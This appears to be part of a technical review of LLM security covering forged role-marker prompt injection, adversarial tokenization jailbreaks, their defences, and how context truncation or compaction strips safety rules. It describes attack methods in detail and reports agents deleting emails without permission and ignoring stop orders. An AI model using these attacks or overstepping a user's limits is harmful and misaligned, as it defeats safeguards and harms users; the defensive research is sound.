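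Some software already follows this principle. The tokenizer code in PyTorch's fine-tuning library encodes special-token strings as regular text. Mistral AI's tokenization is also meant to prevent typed text from producing control tokens. But when Yang and colleagues ran Ministral-3-8B, a newer Mistral model, with standard tokenization, typed markers became special tokens and their forged user turn succeeded every time. The protection seems to depend on the server's tokenizer software.

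An operator can check this by putting the string of every added token into a tool result, whether or not the files flag it as special, and looking for its token ID in that part of the prompt. The operator should repeat the test for user messages and retrieved documents, since a server may handle them differently.

### What subword encoding leaves open

A model may still act on a role marker encoded as subwords because the text looks like a marker. Yang and colleagues measured this by giving five models text to classify or answer questions about, followed by an injected instruction that asked only for a fixed code in the reply. The instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers, 92.8% with forged markers encoded as subwords, and 99.9% with special tokens. The markers' appearance thus accounted for about 30 points of the increase, and using special tokens added only about 7 more.

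This seems to contradict Zhan and colleagues' results, particularly for Llama-3.1-8B, which both groups tested. Subword encoding reduced the success rate of attacks on that model from 98.2% to 39.7% in Zhan and colleagues' study, but only from 100.0% to 99.7% in Yang and colleagues' study. The results probably differ because Yang and colleagues' attack was much easier. It made a harmless request in the user's message, where instructions normally appear, whereas Zhan and colleagues' attack was inside a tool result and had to make an agent call a harmful tool.

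A second experiment supports this explanation. Yang and colleagues added a sentence to the system prompt saying that the user message was data and that the model should ignore instructions in it.

| Model | No markers | Forged turn, special tokens | Forged turn, subwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
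| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

For Llama and Ministral, the sentence stopped nearly all plain-text injections but almost no forged turns, and subword encoding then made a large difference. For GPT-OSS, the sentence had no effect, and neither did subword encoding. Subword encoding therefore helps most when the model already has some resistance to injections that special tokens would otherwise overcome.

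Forged tool results also succeeded less often. Their average success rate across the two models whose templates have a tool role fell from 33.1% to 7.4%, with nearly all of the drop due to Qwen3.8-27B. But forged system turns succeeded more often under subword encoding. Without the defensive sentence, their average success rate rose from 46.9% to 68.0%, and for Llama-3.1 it rose from 25.7% to 90.9%. Yang and colleagues note that subword encoding leaves the marker text inside the live user turn, where the models were more likely to comply. An operator should measure attack success before and after the change, since it can make some attacks more effective.

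An attacker can also adapt by respelling the markers. Zhan and colleagues tried six simple respellings against their encoder, and the best one succeeded on 52.8% of the Llama-3.1 cases, compared with 98.0% without the defence. A search over more than a hundred alternatives raised this to 92.2%. Across the four models, the best alternative came within 1.6 to 12.2 percentage points of the undefended rate. The encoder therefore stops existing attacks that copy the template, but a determined attacker can recover most of the lost success rate.

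### Removing or rejecting markers

A filter can instead delete markers from untrusted text before it reaches the tokenizer. This removes the markers' text as well as their special tokens. In Yang and colleagues' tests, filtering reduced the success rate of forged user turns from 99.9% to 74.6%, more than subword encoding did. Most of the remaining success came from the injected instruction itself, which succeeded 62% of the time without markers.

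However, a deletion filter has to recognise each marker. Chang and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the characters in their forged templates, and on three models the altered versions still succeeded more often than plain-text injections. *MetaBreak* (2025) also reports that attackers can find substitutes for the markers a filter removes.

Filters damage legitimate text too. Yang and colleagues gave models log excerpts containing markers and asked them to copy the excerpt, find the first marker, count the markers or redact them. The models got 2.2% of these tasks right with deletion, 23.0% with a placeholder in place of each marker, and 59.9% with subword encoding. With no defence they got only 8.5%, partly because a model that copies a real end-of-turn token ends its own answer. Most tool results contain no markers, so the damage matters mainly to people who work on language models or their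 logs.

Some programs reject text that contains special tokens. In *Disallowed special token found*, krzysztop describes a coding assistant that rejected a repository of teaching material about language models as context because the files contained such tokens. A forum reply explained that this was a deliberate guard against prompt injection. Rejection is safe for the model, but it also lets anyone who can edit a shared file make it unusable by adding a marker.

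General injection detectors have a similar drawback. Two that Chang and colleagues tested reduced attack success, but they discarded the whole tool result whenever they flagged anything, so the agents completed fewer of the users' tasks. Three prompt-based defences, such as repeating the user's instruction after the tool result, were largely ineffective. Even against agents with these defences, ChatInject succeeded more often than a plain-text injection did against an undefended agent.

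### Separate representations for instructions and data

The defences so far leave the model itself unchanged. Another approach gives the model a signal, attached to every token, that shows whether the token belongs to an instruction or to data. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, do this by rotating the learned vector of each data token. A vector

(a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄, …) becomes (−a₂, a₁, −a₄, a₃, …)

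while tokens in instructions keep their normal vectors. The server decides which form to use from the source of the text, so an attacker can't change it by typing a marker. The method adds no parameters, but the model needs fine-tuning to learn what the rotation means.

Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. They then placed an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt. A model scores well if it follows the instruction only when it is in the instruction part. Compared with standard models that had markers around each part, the rotation raised this score by 12.3 to 44.1 points. On four tests of indirect prompt injection, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, from 15.3% to 8.8%, from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%.

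An earlier method, instructional segment embedding, adds a learned vector to the data tokens instead of rotating them. In the same tests, it improved on the standard models by at most 2 points.

Yang and colleagues later attacked models that Zverev's group had released. Forged system turns succeeded 98.0% of the time on the standard model, 20.6% on the model with added vectors, and never on the model with rotation. But the rotated model was only 74.7% accurate on harmless tasks, compared with 86.1% for the standard model. Zverev and colleagues had found almost no loss on general instruction benchmarks. The drop may be specific to one model or to short classification tasks, so a team that adopts rotation would need to test it on its own tasks.

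Combining defences did not always help. With added vectors, subword encoding reduced forged user turns from 26.0% to 2.0% but raised forged system turns from 20.6% to 63.2%.

All these methods require the server to track where each piece of text came from. This is easy for an email program, where every message body is data, but harder in a general chat, where a user may paste a document and a request into the same message.

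### Training models to rank their sources

Developers also train models to give some roles priority over others. In the instruction hierarchy that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024, the system prompt outranks the user, and tool results come last. A model that applied this ranking reliably would ignore commands in a web page, whatever their wording.

Chang and colleagues point out that the ranking depends on role markers, so a forged marker can move an attacker's text from the lowest rank to the highest. Subword encoding removes the forged special token, but the ranking still fails if the model infers a text's source from something other than the markers.

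Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models can identify a text's role by its style even when the role markers indicate a different role. They trained probes to identify a token's role from the model's hidden states. The training data put identical web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied the probes to a conversation about gardening. Even inside a user turn, the probes assigned text in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text.

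In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate also rose with the confusion, from 2% where the probe measured the least to 70% where it measured the most. This is compatible with Zhan and colleagues' results, because their experiments held the text constant and so could not show the effect of its style. Special tokens and writing style both influence which speaker the model responds to, but the server controls only the tokens.

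Other systems therefore place the separation outside the model. Zhan and colleagues cite work by Debenedetti and colleagues that isolates untrusted data from the program's control flow, so that text in a tool result can't determine which action comes next.

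## When the same text is split into different tokens

Like role markers, any word in a request can be split into tokens in several ways, and a model that refuses a request in its usual tokens may answer the same text when it is split differently. In one test on OLMo-2-7B, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer rose from zero to 40% when the tokens were changed. An attacker can choose the tokens directly only by sending token numbers or running the model, so a server that accepts only text is protected from this form of the attack.

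### One word, many splits

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which Llama 3's tokenizer splits into "p" and "enguin". The same word can also be spelled with other tokens in the vocabulary, such as "peng" and "uin", or the seven single letters. A word of n letters can be cut in n − 1 places, so it has at most 2ⁿ⁻¹ splits, or 64 for "penguin". Many of the pieces are not in the vocabulary, but the number of valid splits still grows exponentially with the length of the text.

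The tokenizer applies its merges in a fixed order, so it always splits the same training text the same way, into its canonical tokens. The model therefore learns almost entirely from canonical tokens. The main exception is text that the model wrote itself. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* describes a model that generates "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", while the tokenizer splits it into "HAV" and "ING".

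### How much ability survives

Models perform surprisingly well on text with non-canonical splits. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the prompts either at random or into single characters. The table shows how much of its normal performance each model kept on average.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
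| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

Some losses are much larger than the average. OLMo-2's accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 85.4% to 48.4% when the text was split into tokens at random. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) found that the losses vary widely by language, and noted that the effect on safety had been shown only for English.

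Models seem to treat unusual splits as spelling mistakes. Llama-3.1-8B repeated unusually split words correctly 92.0% of the time. But when Zheng and colleagues gave it two words, one misspelled and one spelled correctly but split unusually, and asked which was misspelled, it was right only 55.8% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The chat template also affects how models respond to an oddly split prompt. Base models tend to continue it in garbled words, as if imitating its mistakes, while chat models answer in normal text. When the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama base model with a template, 78.6% of the words in its answers were common English words. When they left the template out of both training and testing, the figure was 7.0%.

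Some unusual splits are useful. Grouping digits in threes from the right instead of the left raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers from 36.5% to 70.2%. A developer may therefore have good reason to want control over how text is split.

### Splits that weaken refusals

Geh and colleagues looked for splits that make a model comply. They tested Llama 3 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and OLMo 2 (7 billion), and sampled 32 answers to each request. The table gives two measures for AdvBench. The first is the score from StrongREJECT, an automatic judge that rates from 0 to 1 how much an answer helps with a harmful request. The second, in the last two columns, is the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini rated 5 out of 5 for harmfulness.

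| Model | StrongREJECT, canonical | StrongREJECT, altered split | Rated 5, canonical | Rated 5, altered split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023 | 0.275 | 1.1% | 23.7% |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020 | 0.150 | 0.6% | 6.1% |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015 | 0.214 | 0.3% | 10.8% |

Altered splits can also strengthen attacks that add text to the request. AutoDAN writes a passage before and after the request. With AutoDAN alone, 18.5% of OLMo 2's answers got the highest rating, and adding an altered split raised this to 55.1%. On Llama 3, the added passage made the altered split less effective, and Geh and colleagues suggest that Meta had trained the model against known attacks of that kind.

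Their explanation is a form of mismatched generalization, in which a text keeps its meaning for the model across many of its splits, but safety training is effective on fewer of them. Dedicated safety classifiers had the same weakness. When Llama Guard received the altered tokens, it missed 16.2% of the AdvBench requests instead of 3.3%.

### Who can choose the split

An attacker needs either the model's weights or an interface that accepts token numbers. Most hosted services accept only text, which their own tokenizer then splits in the canonical way. The previous section's encoder, which keeps role markers out of untrusted text, doesn't help if callers can bypass it. Yang and colleagues state that their guarantee doesn't cover services that accept token numbers.

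An attacker who can submit token numbers directly doesn't need much skill. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) found that OLMo-2-7B gave unsafe answers on 22.8% of attempts when requests were split at random into 21 to 40 more tokens than the canonical split. It gave none when the same requests used the canonical split.

The distinction also matters for safety tests, because many attack programs search directly among token sequences, and some of the sequences they find can't come from any text. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for such tests, reports that older programs checked only whether the attacker's added text survived decoding and re-encoding on its own, so they missed tokens that merge where that text meets the request or the template. Re-encoding the whole conversation caught 2% more impossible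 sequences, and in some cases up to 15% of the candidates that had passed the older check were impossible. A tester who skips this check may report a risk that doesn't exist in a service that accepts only text.

### Splitting the prompt or the answer

A developer can also train a model on varied splits so that the choice of split no longer affects its behavior. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) showed in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* that this works for ordinary tasks. Random splits lowered the accuracy of a normally trained one-billion-parameter Llama model by 29.8%, while versions fine-tuned on random splits lost little accuracy.

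Wolf and colleagues prove that it makes a difference which part of the conversation the developer splits. Suppose first that training splits the answer at random. Let y be the text of the answer, s one of its splits, and q(s | y) the probability of choosing that split. The model gives the token sequence s the probability p(s), and p(y) is the sum of p(s) over all splits of y. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, the average loss for this answer is

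average of −log p(s) = −log p(y) + H(q) + KL(q ‖ p)

The last term is the divergence between the random splitting and the probabilities the model gives the splits. It can fall to zero, but H(q), the entropy of the splitting, is fixed because it doesn't depend on the model. If the answer is "penguin" and training uses "p" + "enguin" half the time and "peng" + "uin" the other half, H(q) is log 2, or about 0.69. The loss includes this amount even if the model gives the word a probability of 1, because the split is random. With canonical answers, H(q) is zero.

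Now suppose that training splits only the prompt. Let x be the text of the prompt, s a random split of it, and c(y) the canonical split of the answer. Averaged over prompts, splits and answers, the loss is

average of −log p(c(y) | s) = H(y | x) + KL(true answers ‖ model's answers given s) + average of −log p(c(y) | y, s)

H(y | x) is the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the prompt is known. The second term is zero if the model gives every possible answer its true probability under every split, and the third is zero if the model always writes in canonical tokens. The minimum is therefore H(y | x), the same as in ordinary training. It stays the same because the split is drawn independently of the answer, given the prompt, and so carries no information about what the answer should be. Ordinary training sets the model's behavior for only one split of each prompt. Training on other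 splits sets its behavior for those too, without changing the original optimum.

The experiments agree with the proof. StochasTok, an existing method, splits both prompts and answers. At its strongest setting, it reduced attack success on OLMo-2-7B to 4.5%, but 42% of the model's output tokens were non-canonical. When Wolf and colleagues split only the prompts, that share stayed below 0.1%.

### Training for consistent answers

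Their own method, consistency training, teaches a model to behave on every split as it already behaves on the canonical one. It starts with two copies of the model and keeps one of them, the reference, fixed. For each prompt, the program draws eight random splits of the user's message and leaves the template tokens alone. The reference reads the canonical prompt, the other copy reads each split in turn, and the program measures how far their behavior differs. Training reduces

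L = (d₀ + d₍₁₎ + d₍₂₎) ÷ 3

where d₀ is the difference when both copies read the canonical prompt, and d₍₁₎ and d₍₂₎ are the two largest differences among the eight splits. Using only the worst two saves computing time and had no detectable effect on the results.

One version compares the copies' token predictions along an answer y of up to 128 tokens that the reference wrote:

d(s) = Σⱼ Σᵥ p_ref(v | c(x), y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) · log [p_ref(v | c(x), y₁ … yⱼ₋₁) ÷ p_new(v | s, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)]

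Another compares hidden states in every layer at the last token of the prompt. Neither needs labels or example refusals, because the reference supplies the behavior to copy.

Wolf and colleagues trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts, of which 1,547 were harmful requests from AdvBench and the rest harmless instructions from Alpaca. They then attacked each trained model separately with Geh and colleagues' method, using 200 held-out AdvBench requests. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers. The last column shows how often each model refused harmless questions from XSTest.

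| Training | Attack success, most probable answer | Attack success, sampled answers | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 45.8% | 6.5% |
| Own answers, canonical prompts | 32.5% | 42.6% | 10.2% |
| StochasTok, mild setting | 20.5% | 33.6% | 10.8% |
| Split prompts with example answers | 2.0% | 6.2% | 23.5% |
| Consistency, token predictions | 2.0% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Consistency, hidden states | 3.8% | 3.3% | 6.4% |

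The training prompts had to include both harmful and harmless requests. With only harmless prompts, the first kind of consistency training lowered attack success from 40.0% to just 31.5%, and with only harmful prompts, the model refused more than a third of harmless instructions. The splits also had to be fine enough. In the main experiment, they made prompts 3.62 times as long in tokens on average. When the splits made prompts only 28% longer, attack success was 16.5%.

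Training on more splits of each prompt did not make up for having fewer prompts. When Wolf and colleagues kept an eighth of the prompts on Llama-3.2-3B and replaced the rest with more splits of each, attack success rose from 2.2% to 20.6%, compared with 6.0% when they simply trained on less data. Training on hidden states, this time including those along the answer, was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

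Ordinary fine-tuning can make the problem worse, just as it weakens refusals generally. Training the same OLMo-2 model on canonical Alpaca examples raised attack success from 40.0% to 50.0%.

The absolute rates may be too high. In a sample of 56 answers that Llama Guard had labeled unsafe, only 39 helped with the harmful request. If that share held for the untrained model, its true rate would be about 28% rather than 40%. A second judge's rates were also lower, but they still showed every trained model doing better than the untrained one.

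An earlier version of the study reported 56.5% for the untrained model, but its test accidentally included a format mismatch other than the one being studied. The attack program generated answers without opening an assistant turn, and its search omitted a line break from the template. After Wolf and colleagues corrected both faults and repeated the attacks, the rate was 40.0%.

### What happens to the refusal signal

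To see what the altered splits do inside the model, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on canonical prompts, using the hidden state at the last template token. The refusal probe separates harmful from harmless prompts, and the topic probe sorts harmful prompts into six subjects, such as fraud or weapons. They then tested both probes on 63 other harmful prompts, each split in three ways.

| Tokens of the request | Refusal probe correct | Topic probe correct |
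|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 100.0% | 76.2% |
| Random split | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Split chosen by the attack | 31.7% | 58.7% |

Random splits that added as many tokens as the attack damaged both the refusal signal and the model's information about the subject. Compared with these random splits, the attack's splits did further damage only to the refusal signal. The model still represented the subject fairly well, which it must do to give a useful answer.

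Wolf and colleagues didn't test the end of the request, where Cao and colleagues found the harm signal intact. A refusal-probe accuracy of 31.7% therefore doesn't mean that the model failed to detect the harm.

The model can still refuse if something restores the signal. When the researchers added a refusal direction to the hidden states in 80 attacks that had worked, the model refused 78.7% of the time and gave unsafe answers only 5.0% of the time. A random direction of the same size left 92.5% of the answers unsafe. (The refusal direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts, so it explains the failure but wouldn't make a good defence.)

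After consistency training, the original probe was right on 92.1% of attacked prompts when the training used token predictions and 98.4% when it used hidden states. After training on harmless prompts alone, the probe was right on only 33.3%, even though that training had removed about three quarters of the distance between the hidden states for split and canonical requests. Bringing the states closer together was evidently not enough to protect the part of them that refusal depends on.

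### Costs and other attacks

Consistency training lowered benchmark scores, and the two smaller models lost more than OLMo-2 did. The next table compares the untrained models with the two versions of the training. BEAST adds a computed string of 40 tokens to the request, and Charmer changes up to 20 characters of the request. The last three columns give scores for the untrained models and percentage-point changes for the trained ones. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

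| Model and training | Altered splits | BEAST | Charmer | MMLU | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B, none | 40.0% | 65.5% | 50.0% | 59.7 | 82.3 | 68.2 |
| Token predictions | 2.8% | 81.6% | 41.6% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Hidden states | 3.2% | 45.5% | 46.7% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 32.0% | 41.0% | 48.0% | 57.5 | 75.9 | 69.3 |
| Token predictions | 0.5% | 22.5% | 17.0% | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
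| Hidden states | 1.5% | 17.0% | 36.5% | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, none | 38.5% | 46.5% | 8.5% | 53.2 | 74.5 | 73.0 |
| Token predictions | 9.5% | 73.5% | 3.5% | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Hidden states | 4.0% | 24.5% | 15.5% | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

(The OLMo-2 figures come from separate runs and differ slightly from those above.)

All three models gained protection against altered splits, but not all gained protection against other attacks. Training on token predictions made OLMo-2 and Gemma considerably more vulnerable to BEAST. Wolf and colleagues report that training on hidden states lowered BEAST's success on every model, but for Gemma that result depends on counting broken answers as failed attacks. Under BEAST, 41% of the trained model's answers were broken, for example one word repeated over and over. Llama Guard's unadjusted rate was 64.0%, higher than for the untrained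 model. Counting broken answers as failed attacks is reasonable because they contain nothing harmful, but a model that produces so many of them has not become safer in any useful sense.

### Re-encoding at the server

For a hosted model, restoring the canonical split before the request reaches the model takes much less work. A text-only server does this automatically. A server that accepts token IDs can decode them into text and tokenize it again, making sure that any role markers in the text are encoded as subwords.

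Geh and colleagues call re-encoding a complete solution only if each piece of text has exactly one token. But in practice, several tokens can decode to the same string. In Gemma 2, tokens 330 and 235317 both stand for the letter "q", and the tokenizer has 8,381 such pairs. Re-encoding therefore can't always return the tokens that the caller sent. This is inconvenient for callers who need exact tokens, but re-encoding still removes the attacker's chosen split, because the tokenizer's output is canonical by definition.

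The more practical drawback is that re-encoding a conversation can change the tokens in the model's own earlier replies. If the model wrote "H" and "AVING", re-encoding changes them to "HAV" and "ING" on the next turn. LMSYS (2026) warns that re-applying the template on every call can also trim spaces or repack earlier reasoning, so the tokens of an old message may depend on when the server renders it. This is mainly a problem for developers who train on the recorded conversations, and vLLM can now return the exact token IDs they need. A server can avoid the problem by keeping a record of the tokens it generated and re-encoding only what callers send.

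*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) describes an older defence with a confusingly similar name, "re-tokenization", which skips 20% of the tokenizer's merges at random and so breaks words into smaller pieces. This is meant to disrupt strings that an attacker has computed, but it also moves the request away from the canonical split. Given what random splits did to OLMo-2, an operator should measure its effect on refusals before using it.

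Re-encoding does not reduce accuracy and needs no training, so it is the better choice wherever the operator controls the server. Consistency training is worth considering when callers must control the tokens, or when a developer releases weights and wants refusals to hold despite other people's tokenizer mistakes. Wolf and colleagues did not test splits in the template itself, such as the mistokenized line breaks in the Qwen3 example, because they always kept the template canonical during training.

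A separate safety classifier may also split a text differently from the model it guards. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that 20-token sequences from one classifier became about 35 tokens long under Llama Guard's tokenizer.

### Misspelled requests

Users who can send only text to a model can still change the tokens indirectly by misspelling words. A misspelled word usually splits into more, smaller tokens, and re-encoding can't restore the original tokens because the text itself is different. When Wolf and colleagues replaced eight random characters in each harmful request, the untrained OLMo-2's rate of unsafe answers rose from zero to 19.5%.

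Consistency training helped here even though it used no misspellings. The rate was zero after training on token predictions and 1.0% after training on hidden states, but 26.5% after training on harmless prompts alone. This fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models read unusual splits as misspellings. The protection is much weaker against mistakes an attacker chooses, since Charmer still succeeded on more than 40% of requests to the trained OLMo-2 models.

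*Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (2025) found that respelling words by sound, like altering token splits, preserved meaning better than it preserved safety-related signals. Probes trained on ordinary English worked on the respelled text up to layer 17 and then failed, even though the model still understood the request.

A text-only server can at least check for heavily broken-up text. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting the characters per token, because ciphers and other disguises produce shorter tokens than normal writing does. The check adds almost no computation, since the server has to tokenize the request anyway. A request with only a few misspelled words may still score as normal, so tests of refusals should include some misspelled requests, even for text-only services.

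## Truncation and compaction of long conversations

A long conversation can lose its safety rules when software shortens it to fit the model's length limit. The software either cuts tokens (truncation) or replaces older messages with a summary (compaction). In a test of seven models, none broke a rule while it was in the prompt, but after compaction they broke it in 30% of sessions. Rules kept their effect when they were in a system prompt that the software left intact.

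### Trained refusals and written rules

Safety training changes a model's weights, which truncation does not affect. Other rules exist only as text in the prompt, such as a company's ban on its assistant emailing outsiders or a user's instruction that an agent wait for approval. The model did not learn these rules in training, so nothing makes it follow them once the text is gone.

A safety prompt falls between the two, because it strengthens refusals that the model has partly learned. Losing the prompt can still matter a lot, as it did for the Llama-2 model that Lyu and colleagues fine-tuned on OpenOrca.

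### Which tokens a cut removes

Suppose a model has a context window of W = 8,192 tokens, and the operator reserves a = 1,024 of them for the answer. The system prompt has s = 600 tokens. The history has h = 7,900, including the user's latest question and the opening of the assistant's turn. The excess is

s + h + a − W = 600 + 7,900 + 1,024 − 8,192 = 1,332 tokens

| Method | System prompt left | History left | What disappears |
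|---|---|---|---|
| Cut from the front | 0 | 7,168 | the system prompt and the oldest 732 tokens of history |
| Cut from the end | 600 | 6,568 | the newest 1,332 tokens |
| Protect the system prompt | 600 | 6,568 | the oldest 1,332 tokens of history |

Cutting from the front removes the whole system prompt, and the remaining conversation still looks normal. Cutting from the end keeps the system prompt but removes the assistant's role marker and some or all of the latest question. Keeping the system prompt and dropping the oldest messages is the best of the three methods, but it still loses any rule the user gave early in the conversation. A cut at a fixed token count can also fall inside a message and leave text with no role marker before it. Dropping whole messages avoids this.

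### Refusing, cutting or protecting

Some serving programs reject input that is too long. vLLM and OpenAI's Responses API both return an error by default, but can truncate the input instead if the caller asks.

In vLLM, the caller chooses how many tokens to keep and which side to cut. If the caller asks for the longest prompt that fits, vLLM reserves one token for the answer. In the example above, it would keep 8,191 tokens. A cut from the front would remove 309 tokens and leave the second half of the system prompt.

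OpenAI's automatic truncation setting drops items from the beginning of the conversation. In the forum post *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior*, a developer reported that it cut inputs of more than about 75,000 tokens to around 72,000, although the models accept far more. The setting may therefore drop items well before the context window is full.

A rule can also disappear without truncation. According to OpenAI's reference, when a request continues from an earlier response, the instructions sent with that response don't carry over, so the application has to send them again each time.

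Other programs truncate input without telling the caller. Ollama, which runs models on a user's own computer, can do this early in a conversation. According to Ollama's *Context length*, the default window is about 4,000 tokens on machines with less than 24 GiB of graphics memory, while agents need at least 64,000. FAUN.dev's *Silent Truncation*, part of an independent course, explains that Ollama drops the oldest messages, keeps system messages where it can, and records the cut only in its debugging log. A connector in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models, removes tokens from the start of any prompt that exceeds a limit, 2,048 tokens by default.

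Cohere's *How Does Prompt Truncation Work?* describes an option that drops the least relevant retrieved documents, never removes the last few messages, and returns an error if the prompt still doesn't fit.

### Summaries in place of history

Files and tool results quickly fill an agent's context window. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how common coding agents handle this. When the token count passes a threshold set below the window size, OpenAI's Codex has the model summarise the conversation, and the summary replaces the history in later requests. Gemini CLI works similarly, while Claude Code and OpenCode can also shorten or remove old tool outputs.

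Each later compaction starts from the previous summary, so a rule missing from that summary stays missing unless someone restates it. Codex shows users a warning that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate.

The summarizer also has to choose what to keep before the next request arrives. A rule against deleting emails may look unimportant while the agent is only reading them. A summary can fail even when its future use is known. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Anthropic's compaction service 15,000 items and explained that later questions would only be about whether an item was among them. The answers were little better than random guesses, and a standard data structure of the same size did much better.

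Services differ in what they preserve word for word. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes a method in which the interface drops every message block before the summary, so an earlier rule in a user message survives only if the summary includes it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* lists ways to keep recent turns unchanged, such as pausing after the summary so the application can restore them.

Operators can also write their own summary prompt and ask for all rules to be kept. However, AWS's *Compaction*, the documentation for the same feature on Amazon's cloud, notes that a custom prompt completely replaces the default, so the operator must also write instructions for the rest of the summary. Inspect, an evaluation toolkit from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), avoids part of the problem by preserving system and input messages during summary compaction.

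### The deleted emails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, reported on X that OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, had deleted emails from her inbox. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", as quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

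The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue wrote that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent lost her instruction. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent also ignored two differently worded orders to stop, and she had to end its processes on the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while Windows Central reported that it deleted hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent reportedly attempted to delete emails.

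Compaction is a plausible cause, but nobody has published the evidence to confirm it. All of these accounts rely on Yue's own description, and none includes the summary that supposedly lacked the instruction. Yue had also tried to delete every instruction for the agent to be proactive, and said she might have missed one.

### Repeating the failure in an experiment

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with an agent based on gpt-oss-120b. They gave it tools to list, read and delete emails, and told it to suggest deletions but not to act without permission. Once the context exceeded 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it. The researchers then sent a short message such as "continue", which gave no permission to delete anything.

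Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary kept the rule in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped it (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%).

Restating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining failures may have happened because a summary can change the task as well as lose the rule. In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

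### Governance Decay

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured the same failure across more models and rules. Each session began with a rule, continued with harmless work that lengthened the history, and ended with a request to break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call, for example by looking for an email recipient outside the permitted domain. The study ran every combination of seven models, nine tasks and seven conditions three times, for a total of 1,323 sessions.

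The table shows how often each model broke the rules. In the last two columns, an attacker also tried to remove the rule from the summary by adding either a large amount of text or an instruction for the summarizer.

| Model | No rule given | Rule in full history | After compaction | With bulk text | With hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% | 48% | 59% |
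| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% | 7% | 22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 33% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% | 44% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% | 37% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% | 19% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 0% | 30% | 26% | 28% |

On average, compaction undid well over half of the rules' effect. DeepSeek broke the rules in 16 of 27 sessions after compaction, compared with 10 of 27 when it had never received them. Chen suggests that a summary can make the forbidden task seem normal, but with so few sessions the difference could be chance. The overall increase in violations after compaction is more certain. In a larger run with five of the models, it was 37 percentage points (95% confidence interval 31 to 43).

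A judge model checked whether the summary had kept the rule in 405 compacted histories from the five models, including those under attack. Agents never broke the rule in the 90 cases where the summary kept it, but broke it in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it. That is close to the 37% in the inbox experiment, although the tasks and models were different.

A test on GLM-5.1 separated the effect of losing a rule from the effect of conversation length. The model always obeyed the rule when given the unshortened history of 5,900 tokens. When given a summary that omitted the rule, the model broke it 60% of the time. Adding the rule back to the same summary reduced violations to zero.

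### Which rules disappear

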